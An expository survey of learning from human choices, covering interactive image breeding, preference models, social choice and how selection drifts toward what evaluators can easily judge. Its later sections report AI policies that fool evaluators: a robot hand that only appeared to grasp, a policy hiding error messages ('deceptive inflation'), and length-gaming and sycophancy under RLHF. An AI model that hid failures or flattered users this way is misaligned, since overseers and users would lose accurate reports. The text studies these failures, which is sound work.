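*EvoIsland* (Ivanov, Willett and Jacob, 2022) lets one person breed several lines of images at once. The iPad app shows BigGAN images as hexagonal tiles, and tiles that touch form an "island" that evolves separately from the others. A new tile inherits mostly from its neighbours. The user can divide an island by removing a tile that connects its parts, or join two islands by placing a tile between them. An automatic mode removes the tiles closest to their island's average, so each island becomes more varied over time.

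Quality diversity algorithms also keep many kinds of candidate, but somebody has to define what counts as a different kind. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) learns this definition from people's judgements. A person sees three candidates and says which of two is more like the third. The program fits a measure of similarity to these answers, then searches for good candidates that differ by that measure. Ding and colleagues report that this did better than methods that find differences automatically, and about as well as hand-written measures on standard robot tasks. It also made a text-to-image generator's output more varied. People's choices help the search find varied candidates, and a separate score can measure quality.

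### Models that help a tired breeder

A program can save the user some work by learning to predict which candidates the user will like. Takagi's 2001 survey describes several programs that did this, for instance with a neural network trained on the user's earlier ratings. Researchers call such a model a *surrogate fitness function*. The program might use it to screen 1,000 candidates and show only the most promising 15 to the user, who still makes the final choice.

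A learned model of taste may hide stepping stones to other kinds of image. If it has learned that someone likes alien faces, it may filter out a face whose eyes are turning into wheels. Showing a few candidates whose predicted ratings are low or uncertain would reduce this risk.

*Preference galleries* use the model's uncertainty to help choose what to show. *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) describes one that helps people find the right look for a computer-generated material, such as a metal or a plastic. The user picks the better of two images, and the program fits a Gaussian process, a model that gives every combination of settings a predicted score and a margin of uncertainty. The program then chooses what to show using *expected improvement*, a measure of how much a new candidate is likely to beat the best so far. A candidate's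 expected improvement can be high because its predicted score is high or because that score is very uncertain. Brochu and colleagues later used a similar gallery for animations of smoke.

Galleries work best when there are few settings. Feith and Rueckert (2024) note in *Integrating Human Expertise in Continuous Spaces* that this kind of search gets significantly worse from about ten settings, and that with more than 20 it can't find a good result in a few hundred steps. BigGAN's latent vector in EvoIsland has 128 numbers, which would be hard to search directly with a gallery.

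Feith and Rueckert let people edit the best candidate as well as judge it. The user can change its settings by hand and mark some as good enough, and the program then concentrates on the rest. They tested this on a pole-balancing task with 15 settings and a known reward. The automatic search stalled after about 20 attempts, and most versions with human help overtook it by the 35th.

Reducing a breeder's fatigue does not necessarily require a learned model of taste. In Woolley and Stanley's maze experiment, runs in which novelty search explored for people finished 3.5 times faster than runs with novelty search alone, even counting the time spent waiting for a person. The robots' networks were also much simpler, averaging 0.5 hidden nodes compared with 3.3. The people already knew what success looked like, so the experiment provides little evidence about searches without a clear goal.

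### Comparing groups

Kompatscher and colleagues' groupwise method treats a choice between two groups of five clips as five pairwise comparisons instead of all 25 possible ones. Five are enough to include every clip, and using all 25 often left policies stuck on mediocre behaviour.

The 69.34% improvement reported earlier came from simulated choosers with access to the task's true reward. Those that explored and compared groups gave 690 preferences on average, while those that compared pairs gave 400. When both gave the same number, exploring still did better, but not by a statistically significant margin. Under the same limit, groups picked by the program did worse than pairs. Groups therefore seem to help mainly by producing more preferences, although choosing what to compare may also help. The simulated explorers had an unfair advantage in choosing, because they used the true rewards to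 pick groups ranging evenly from bad to good.

Ten people who worked with reinforcement learning also tried both interfaces, giving 21 minutes of feedback on each. Their error rate was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with pairs. Policies trained on their group choices earned an average reward of 1,043, compared with 648 for pairs, but ten people were too few to rule out chance. The participants rated the group interface more useful and the pairwise one easier to use.

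### A preference model that people can read

*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) applies pairwise choices to problems with several conflicting goals. In its car-design example, the goals are low weight, low deceleration in a crash and little intrusion into the cabin. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm can find many good compromises but leaves the person to choose among them.

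Their program instead learns a decision tree from the person's choices and uses it to steer evolution. To find the first branch, it tests different thresholds on each goal. For each threshold, it counts the comparisons in which the winner is above it and the loser below, and those in which the reverse is true. It then divides the absolute difference between the two counts by the total number of comparisons.

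Suppose three designs have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on one goal. A person prefers the 0.4 design to both others, and the 0.2 design to the 0.8 design. A threshold of 0.3 scores zero because two comparisons are between designs on opposite sides of it, and one favours the higher value while the other favours the lower. A threshold of 0.6 scores two thirds because two of the three comparisons cross it and both favour the lower value. The program therefore splits at 0.6 first, then uses the remaining comparison to split at 0.3, which leaves values between 0.3 and 0.6 as the preferred range.

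In the car example, 12 questions were enough to find designs close to the chooser's favourite. The backflip needed 900, partly because its reward model had to learn which movements mattered, while three meaningful numbers already described each car. The chooser in the car example was a program with a fixed formula for its preferences, as in all of that study's tests, so the result does not show how many questions a real person would need.

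The resulting tree gave high scores to cars with cabin intrusion below 0.07 metres and a weight of at least 1,676 kilograms. The chooser wanted lighter cars, but heavier designs scored well because they allowed less intrusion or gentler deceleration. A readable model makes such a rule easy to spot, but a reader could still mistake it for a taste for heavy cars.

Narrowing the search also meant that, on test problems with four goals, the best design the program found was typically 7% worse for the chooser than the best one from ordinary evolution, which kept searching everywhere. Two rival preference-based methods narrowed the search more, and their best designs were 76% and 131% worse. With ordinary evolution, however, a person would have to find that best design among 96. Quadt and colleagues also keep an archive of varied designs outside the preferred region, so that the search can move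 quickly if the person's preferences change.

### When each method suits

Breeding works well when someone is interested in looking, wants one or a few results, and does not yet know what they will be. The user can change their mind without harm and may enjoy the surprises. Breeding works poorly for a task that comes up thousands of times, because somebody would have to breed every result.

A learned reward is better for repeated tasks with a fairly stable standard. In Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, people took about five hours to make 5,500 comparisons. If the trained system then handles a million requests, that is less than 0.02 seconds of human judgement per request. Five hours of comparisons would be hard to justify for a single poster. If the standard changes often, as it might for fashionable clothes, developers have to keep collecting comparisons and retraining the model.

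Some projects could use both methods in turn. A furniture designer might start by breeding chair designs without knowing what kind to look for. Once their taste had settled, the designer could compare designs to train a reward model, use it to screen thousands more, and then check the highest-scoring ones by eye.

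## What must be true of the people choosing?

Scores fitted to choices are useful only if people choose roughly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The model gives every candidate one score and treats each choice as noisy evidence of which score is higher. People's preferences must therefore not be circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Their mistakes must be random and become rarer as the gap between the candidates' scores grows, and their taste must stay the same while the comparisons are collected. If several people supply the comparisons, they must share one set of scores and answer honestly.

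### What a comparison of behaviour expresses

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the *partial return* and argue that people also care about the state in which a clip ends, which the total leaves out.

Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches an exit, and two clips both show it starting four steps away. In one clip the robot takes two steps towards the exit, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will be evenly split, although most would surely prefer the first.

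Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible course. If *V* is the most reward the robot could still collect from a given position and *R* is the clip's total reward, then, when actions have certain outcomes,

regret = *V*(start) − [*R* + *V*(end)]

The robot that approaches the exit has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0. The other robot ends six steps from the exit, so its regret is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. The logistic formula, applied to regret so that less is better, gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

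The models can also make opposite predictions. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, one car is speeding towards a wall but has not hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second car has lost reward so far, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first.

Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did. The regret model also led to policies that better matched what people wanted. But it assumes that people can recognise the best course of action, which is less likely in tasks they don't understand well.

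If people judge by regret but a developer treats their answers as judgements of total reward, the fitted function approximates how much worse each action is than the best one available, rather than the reward itself. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) explores a possible repair, changing how people answer so that developers can keep the simpler partial-return model.

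The distinction matters much less for a chatbot's answers to a single prompt. Knox and colleagues show that the two models coincide when both candidates start from the same point, run to the end and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions.

### Preferences that go round in circles

A preference is *transitive* if someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Scores cannot represent preferences that form a circle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

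In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that individuals sometimes choose in circles. He used five gambles in which larger prizes came with lower chances of winning. In a modern version, the gambles range from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Someone who ignores small differences in the odds might choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles but the better odds between the first and last, which would make a circle. Tversky showed eight people each of the ten pairs 20 times, and counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time.

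Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show why this way of counting can mislead. They describe a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places, three times a week. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, and just as often picks the library over the coffee shop and the coffee shop over the alumni centre. She explains that she always picks the place nearer to where she has been teaching, which is different on each of the three days. Each day's choices follow a consistent ranking by distance, but the totals form a cycle.

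A better test asks whether any mixture of consistent rankings could have produced the choices. For any three options, this requires

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For example, someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. This requirement is much weaker than the Bradley–Terry model's. In the earlier example of choices that did not fit a single scale, the rates were 75%, 75% and 60%. The first two rates require the third to be at least 50%, so a person with a consistent ranking on each occasion could have produced all three.

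Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. Six of the eight people had choice rates outside the limits, but chance could easily explain all but one of these violations, even though Tversky had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to choosing in circles. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unselected students and three sets of gambles, which gave 54 sets of choices. Two of the 54 broke the limits significantly, both from the same student. At a 5% significance level, chance alone could produce two or three.

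Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many people's majority choices formed predictable cycles. Their model attributes this to people comparing odds and prizes separately. But *Risky decision making* notes that several other attempts to replicate Tversky's study did not find his pattern. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, compares a rival approach with that of Regenwetter and colleagues, which assumes that a person draws afresh from a mixture of preferences at every choice. That assumption may be wrong if people remember and repeat their answers.

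The evidence that one person at one moment has circular preferences is therefore weak. Circles in the totals are a more serious problem for reward learning, because a reward model learns from totals. They can also arise when the totals combine choices from different people, even if each person is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

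One fix is to stop looking for a single best answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes *maximal lotteries*, which assign a probability to each answer so that no other assignment would win more than half of the comparisons against it. In the three-person example, each answer gets a probability of one third. If one answer beats every other by a majority, it gets a probability of 1. *Nash learning from human feedback* trains a language model towards the same kind of solution by having it compete against versions of itself, without first reducing the preferences to scores.

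### Options that resemble each other

The Bradley–Terry model extends to choices from larger sets, where the chance of picking a candidate is its worth divided by the total worth of everything on offer. Adding a third candidate therefore cannot change the odds between the first two, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

The model can fail when two options are nearly identical. Suppose someone picks a face half the time and a landscape half the time, and a program then adds an almost identical face. The model predicts that they will pick each image a third of the time. But a person who is in the mood for a landscape half the time will still pick it half the time, and will pick each face a quarter of the time. The odds of picking the original face over the landscape were even and are now 1 to 2. A program that learns from picks among 15 images may therefore underrate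 an image because the batch contains near-copies of it.

Showing people only pairs avoids this particular problem, but the set of candidates still influences the fitted scores. The reason lies in what the fit does. When it has found the best scores, every candidate's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate:

average of σ(*s*_A − *s*_X) = average of P(A preferred to X)

Both averages run over the candidates X that A may face. Raising A's score always raises the left side, so the candidates' scores have the same order as their average win rates. Voting theorists call the average win rate the *Borda count*, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the voting rule in the eighteenth century. The result is exact when there is unlimited data and each candidate can have any score.

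Suppose 100 people rank three answers as follows.

| Ranking, best first | People |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 |
| B, C, A | 15 |
| C, B, A | 15 |
| B, A, C | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 |

A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. B loses to A but beats C by 75 to 25, so it averages 57.5% and A gets the highest score. Now suppose we add a paraphrase of C that people rank next to C, and nobody changes their mind about the original three. A still wins 60% against every rival, but B has another opponent that it beats 75% of the time. B's average rises to 63.3%, and the reward model now ranks B first.

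Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that weights each candidate by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. C and its paraphrase would then roughly share the weight that C had alone. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness between answers.

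### Mistakes and changes of taste

Mistakes do limited harm if they affect all comparisons equally. Suppose people pick the worse candidate 25% of the time, however large the gap. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that mistakes are rarer when the gap is large. Fitting it to three candidates gives reward gaps of about 0.76 between neighbours, which predicts that people will pick the better of two neighbours 68% of the time and the best over the worst 82% of the time, rather than 75% for both. The fitted rewards still rank the candidates correctly, but the wrong gaps can affect training, because training balances the size of each reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

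Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a more general version. If the random part of people's judgements has the same distribution for every candidate and meets a mild technical condition, the fitted scores rank the candidates by their average value.

The order can go badly wrong if judgements vary much more for some candidates than for others. In the researchers' simulated test, each candidate is a number between 0 and 1. Candidates below 0.8 are always worth their number. From 0.8 up, a candidate is worth twice its number half the time and nothing the other half, so its average value is still its number. Candidate 1 therefore has the highest average value, but it wins only 55% of its comparisons, the same as a candidate worth 0.45. The fitted scores closely followed these win rates, so they were highest for candidates just below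 0.8.

Changes of taste have a similar effect. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the day of the week in the adviser example. A model given the day could predict all her choices, while a model without it would give the three meeting places equal scores. Developers can add such information to the input if they know what matters and have recorded it.

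### People who disagree

The most important hidden context is usually who made the choice. Developers commonly pool comparisons from many people, who often disagree, and fit one set of scores to all of them.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, and 40% prefer B by 10 units. If everyone always chooses the answer they like better, A wins 60% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The average person's benefit from getting A instead of B is

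0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4

B is therefore better on average by 3.4 units. The 40% could care ten times as much and the fit would not change.

With more than two answers, the Borda count behaves similarly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it equals the average percentile at which people rank an answer among all the candidates. An answer that moves from second place to first in someone's ranking gains the same amount whether that person finds it slightly or vastly better than the answer it overtakes. This can be an advantage, since it stops a small group with extreme preferences from deciding the result. The Borda count also favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate, much as averaged ratings favoured mediocre images in Lehman and Miikkulainen's preliminary tests.

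Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with an imagined chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, which seriously hurts the minority who need them.

Mistakes in people's choices can help the fit get the order right. If each person in the first example follows the Bradley–Terry model individually, the 60% who slightly prefer A choose it only 73% of the time, while the others almost always choose B. A then wins just 44% of comparisons, so the fit correctly puts B ahead, but the gap of 0.25 is far too small. If the majority preferred A by 3 units instead of 1, A would win 57% of comparisons and the fit would put A ahead, even though B would still be better on average by 2.2.

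*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies how much this loss of information can reduce people's average benefit. It measures the loss by *distortion*, the best possible average benefit divided by the average benefit the chosen policy delivers, in the worst case that fits the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues set out its results for people who follow the Bradley–Terry model with sharpness η, where a higher η means fewer mistakes. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the usual method's worst-case distortion is at least about η when η is large, and it may grow as fast as η². If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee distortion below about η/2, which maximal lotteries achieve. The possible loss grows as people become more accurate, because their mistakes are the only clue to how much they care.

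Collecting more information from each person would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is, under certain assumptions about their preferences. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel. Developers can then fit a separate reward model for each group or user, but they still have to decide what to do when everyone must share one result.

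All of these results let each answer have its own score, but real reward models calculate scores from an answer's features. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can score one answer below another even if everyone prefers the first. This can happen because the model has to use the same weights for all comparisons, and getting many other comparisons right may require weights that get this one wrong.

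### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each candidate a range of possible scores. In one version, the model predicts an average μ and a spread σ for each candidate. If Φ(*x*) is the area under a standard normal curve to the left of *x*, the chance that people prefer A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

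This is Thurstone's law for uncorrelated impressions, except that the spread now also covers differences between people. A second version divides the scale into fixed levels and predicts the probability of each. Developers can take a wide spread as a sign that something outside the model's input is affecting people's choices.

The researchers tested this on a public set of comparisons of chatbot answers. In half of the comparisons, people judged which answer was more helpful, and in the other half, which was less harmful. The researchers pooled the two halves without giving the model labels to tell them apart. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one, using prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers.

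| Reward model | Comparisons used | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious models judge each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, so an answer that is very helpful by one standard and harmful by the other gets a low score. The improvement came from this caution, not from the ranges alone. When the researchers judged answers by their average scores, the two new models preferred the harmful answer 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. The researchers tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

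Distributional learning cannot recover the missing average in the example of A and B. A 60% win rate could come from a divided population or from people who hardly care either way, and one pair of answers is not enough for the model to distinguish them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people simply choose what they prefer, no method can always recover the order of average values from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

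### Honest answers

People who care about the result may have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the table of 100 people, A comes first with an average win rate of 60%. Ten people rank B first, A second and C last. If they claim to prefer C to A, A's win rate against C falls to 50% and its average to 55%. B then has the highest average, at 57.5%.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest evaluator can do almost unlimited damage to one recent method for combining different people's preferences. In the paper's example, the evaluator gains great influence over the policy by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

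A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with *k* evaluators delivers at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

Under further assumptions about which policies are possible, fitting a separate reward function for each evaluator and taking the median weight for each feature can do better. Suppose five people give a feature weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the last person claims 50 instead, the average jumps from 3 to 12 but the median stays at 3. The full method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates. It leaves only a small incentive to lie, and its policy approaches the best one as the numbers of evaluators and comparisons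 grow.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that each person's preferences are already known or reported in full, and ask how to combine them. They show that two simple rules are strategyproof if each person's benefit is a weighted sum of known features. One rule holds a vote on every decision the system will face, counting which option each person prefers but not by how much. The other picks a person at random and follows their preferences. Neither rule guarantees the best average result. In the 60%/40% example, B has the higher average, but a vote always chooses A and a random pick chooses A 60% of the time.

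These proofs show what dishonest evaluators could do, but not how often they do it. A contractor who will never use the finished system has little reason to lie about which answer is better, but users rating a chatbot's answer to a political question may have more.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons cannot fully reveal a reward function, even when the people choosing are honest, consistent and have identical tastes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies which reward functions would produce exactly the same data. More data of that kind cannot distinguish between them.

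This is harmless if all of them lead to the same behaviour. A well-known example is *potential shaping*, which assigns a number Φ to every situation and adds

γ · Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The policy gains something for entering a promising situation and gives it back on leaving, so the best policy stays the same. Shaping also leaves every clip's regret unchanged. People who judge by regret therefore cannot reveal which shaped version is the true one, but a developer who only wants the best policy does not need to know.

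Other gaps do affect behaviour. Suppose someone never makes mistakes and prefers result A to B and B to C. Their choices do not show whether B is nearly as good as A or hardly better than C, so they cannot determine whether a policy should accept B or take an even chance of A or C. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people make more mistakes when results are closer in value, and those mistakes would supply the missing information. Knox and colleagues likewise prove that the partial-return model may fail to determine the best policy when choices are noiseless.

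Human comparisons can also leave the reward undetermined for events that never occur in training. If a robot's simulator has no stairs, comparing clips from the simulator can't show how bad it is to fall down them. Two reward functions may give the same rewards everywhere in the simulator but lead to different behaviour in a house with stairs, which is a risk for developers who reuse a reward model in a new setting.

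### What breeding requires

Breeding images with a single user requires few of these assumptions. The program never calculates a score, so the user's choices do not have to fit a scale or reflect a stable taste. The user can prefer a face to a landscape in one batch and the landscape to the face in the next, and the program can still breed from each choice.

Users who can branch do not have to agree with each other. They also have little to gain from picking an image they don't like, because they would then have to continue breeding from it. Disagreement and tactical voting do matter in systems that pool votes, such as the Living Image Project.

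Breeding requires a person who notices a promising variant when it appears. A variant that the user overlooks leaves no descendants unless they later go back to that batch, whereas a missed detail in reward learning is a small error in one comparison among hundreds. Suppose one batch in ten contains an image that could lead to something new. A user who always notices such an image has an 88% chance of finding at least one over 20 generations, while a user who notices it half the time has a 64% chance.

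Promising images can also look nothing like the images later bred from them, as with the early ancestors of Picbreeder's Eye. The user who bred the Eye had to see something worth keeping in each batch, but did not need to foresee the result.

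## When does selection drift toward what is easy to judge?

If a chooser keeps overlooking the same flaw, selection can make that flaw more common. This is a bigger problem than overlooking a promising image, which loses one line of descent. *Visible quality* is whatever a chooser can assess in the time given, and *hidden quality* is whatever else matters. Selection nearly always improves visible quality, but its effect on hidden quality depends mostly on how the two are correlated among the candidates.

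### Correlated response

Darwin noticed in the first chapter of the *Origin* that pigeons with short beaks also have small feet. A fancier who selects for short beaks will therefore get smaller feet too, without looking at the feet. Breeders call this a *correlated response*. For one round of selection, a short formula gives its size. If *S* is the score the chooser selects by and *T* is any trait, then on average

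change in *T* = *i* · Cov(*T*, *S*) / SD(*S*)

Cov(*T*, *S*) is the covariance of the trait with the score, which is positive if the two tend to be high together. SD(*S*) is the standard deviation of the score, and *i* is how many standard deviations the winner's score lies above the average. For the best of 15 candidates, *i* is 1.736.

Suppose visible quality *V* and hidden quality *H* each have a variance of 1, and the chooser picks the candidate with the highest *V* + 0.3*H*, so hidden quality counts a little. Suppose also that the chosen candidate's score is, on average, 1.736 standard deviations above the mean. If *V* and *H* are independent, the score has a standard deviation of √1.09, or 1.044, so selection raises *V* by 1.736 × 1/1.044 = 1.66 and *H* by 1.736 × 0.3/1.044 = 0.50. If their correlation is −0.5, the standard deviation falls to 0.889 and the covariance of *H* with the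 score is −0.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, so selection lowers *H* by 1.736 × 0.2/0.889 = 0.39.

| Correlation of *V* and *H* | Change in *V* | Change in *H* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.66 | +0.50 |
| −0.3 | +1.66 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +1.66 | −0.39 |
| −0.8 | +1.69 | −1.11 |

*H* falls whenever the correlation is below −0.3, even though the chooser gives *H* some weight. The middle column hardly changes, so someone who sees only visible quality could not tell these cases apart.

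The winner may still be better overall. With a correlation of −0.5, the gain in visible quality (*V*) is 4.25 times the loss in hidden quality (*H*), so the winner is worse overall only if hidden quality matters more than 4.25 times as much as visible quality.

These figures assume that both traits are normally distributed and that selection happens only once. Choosing from more candidates makes the changes larger without reversing them. With 1,000 candidates, *i* is 3.24 and *H* falls by 0.73 instead of 0.39. Breeding over many generations is less predictable, because offspring may inherit only part of a parent's advantage, and mutation and selection can change the correlation itself.

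### Faces, symmetry and the front page

There is little evidence that breeders' choices drift toward what is easy to judge. A Picbreeder user sees the whole image, so the most likely drift is toward whatever people recognise fastest, such as faces and symmetrical shapes. The site has plenty of both, but the Gaussian functions in its networks produce left-right symmetry whatever people choose. A fair test would compare the number of symmetrical images in lineages that people bred with the number in equally long lineages bred by random choice.

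The influence of the front page is just as hard to measure. Users branched far more often from top-rated images than from others, but this may be because they liked those images or because the front page showed them first. The site's designers could have separated these explanations by putting some randomly chosen images on the front page.

Users cannot see the networks behind the images, but selecting images seems to have slightly improved the networks too, judging by the orderly structure that Huizinga and colleagues found in some of them.

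### A hand that seemed to grasp

A much clearer case is the simulated robot hand in OpenAI's 2017 account of reward learning, which only appeared to grasp an object. Evaluators watched through a single camera, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object. The evaluators couldn't see how far the hand was from the object, so the researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help them judge depth.

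Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of evaluators who see only part of what happened. They assume that evaluators form a belief about the rest and compare behaviours by how good they believe them to be. On average, then,

impression = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Suppose training finds the policy that looks best to evaluators, but its true value is lower than that of the best available policy. Since it looks at least as good, evaluators must overestimate it more than they do the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*, in which the policy gives up some true value to remove evaluators' doubts.

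In deceptive inflation, a policy hides its failures and so looks better to evaluators than it is. Suppose an agent installs software, and a working installation is worth 10 points and a failed one is worth nothing. One policy works carefully, succeeds 80% of the time and leaves error messages in the log. Its true value is 8 points on average, and evaluators estimate it correctly. Another policy succeeds only half the time but suppresses the error messages. If evaluators take a clean log as proof of success, they value this policy at 10 points, although its true value is 5.

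To illustrate overjustification, suppose an installation always works and is worth 10 points, but prints nothing. Evaluators think it has an even chance of having failed, so they value it at 5. A version that prints a long running commentary convinces them that it worked, but wastes 1 point's worth of time. Its true value is 9 and evaluators also value it at 9, so training would select it over the better, silent version.

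The theory doesn't require the policy to intend anything. It also suggests a possible repair, which is to interpret the evaluators' choices using a model of what they could see. Lang and colleagues show that this is sometimes enough to recover the true values, up to an arbitrary constant. In other cases, different sets of values would have produced the same choices, so modelling can't distinguish them.

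### Length and style

People can see the length and formatting of a written answer at a glance, but checking its facts takes time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention policies at OpenAI that wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They suggest two ways this could happen. Longer answers may really be better within the range of lengths that people compared, and the reward model then wrongly extends the pattern to answers of any length. Or good answers may be long because they are informative, in which case selecting for length produces longer answers with no more information.

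*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a reward model learned from votes on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A language model trained to score well on that reward model wrote longer, lower-quality answers.

Statisticians can adjust for length by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*s*_A − *s*_B + *g* · (*L*_A − *L*_B))

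*L* measures an answer's length, and *g* is a weight fitted to the votes at the same time as the scores. Further terms can cover headings, bold type and lists. The operators of Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and vote on two chatbots' answers, have used this approach to adjust their model rankings.

Suppose the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 60% of the time. The length term is then ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If a model's longer answers win 70% of the time, its total advantage is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Subtracting 0.41 leaves 0.44, so the model would win about 61% of the time against answers of the same length. But if its answers are longer because they contain more useful information, this adjustment underestimates their quality.

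Correcting the training objective seems to help less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in direct preference optimisation and similar methods. The correction changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting model, but training too hard still made answers worse, possibly more so than without the correction. This fits the idea that selection can shift from length to the many other visible features. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

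### Sycophancy

A chatbot shows *sycophancy* when it agrees with or flatters users it should correct or question. The preference data only weakly support many researchers' theory that human feedback causes sycophancy because people vote for answers that agree with them.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined three sets of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to rate how far each answer agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and then checked how often people had preferred the more agreeable answer.

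| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' choices of the more helpful answer, and Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, because the user was right. When users made valid factual claims, the more agreeable answer was favoured by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while participants in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends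 on who is choosing and what they are asked to judge. They also warn that a reward model might generalise from the valid claims and learn to favour agreement even when the user is wrong.

A small preference in the data can nevertheless have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the effect from a rule much like the breeders'. Let *g* be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β,

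change in the average of *g* = Cov(*g*, e^(*r*/β)) / *Z*

Here *r* is the reward, *Z* is the average of e^(*r*/β), and both *Z* and the covariance are calculated over the starting model's answers. The formula is exact for the best possible policy and doesn't assume normal distributions. When the penalty is strong, the change is close to Cov(*g*, *r*)/β, so agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average.

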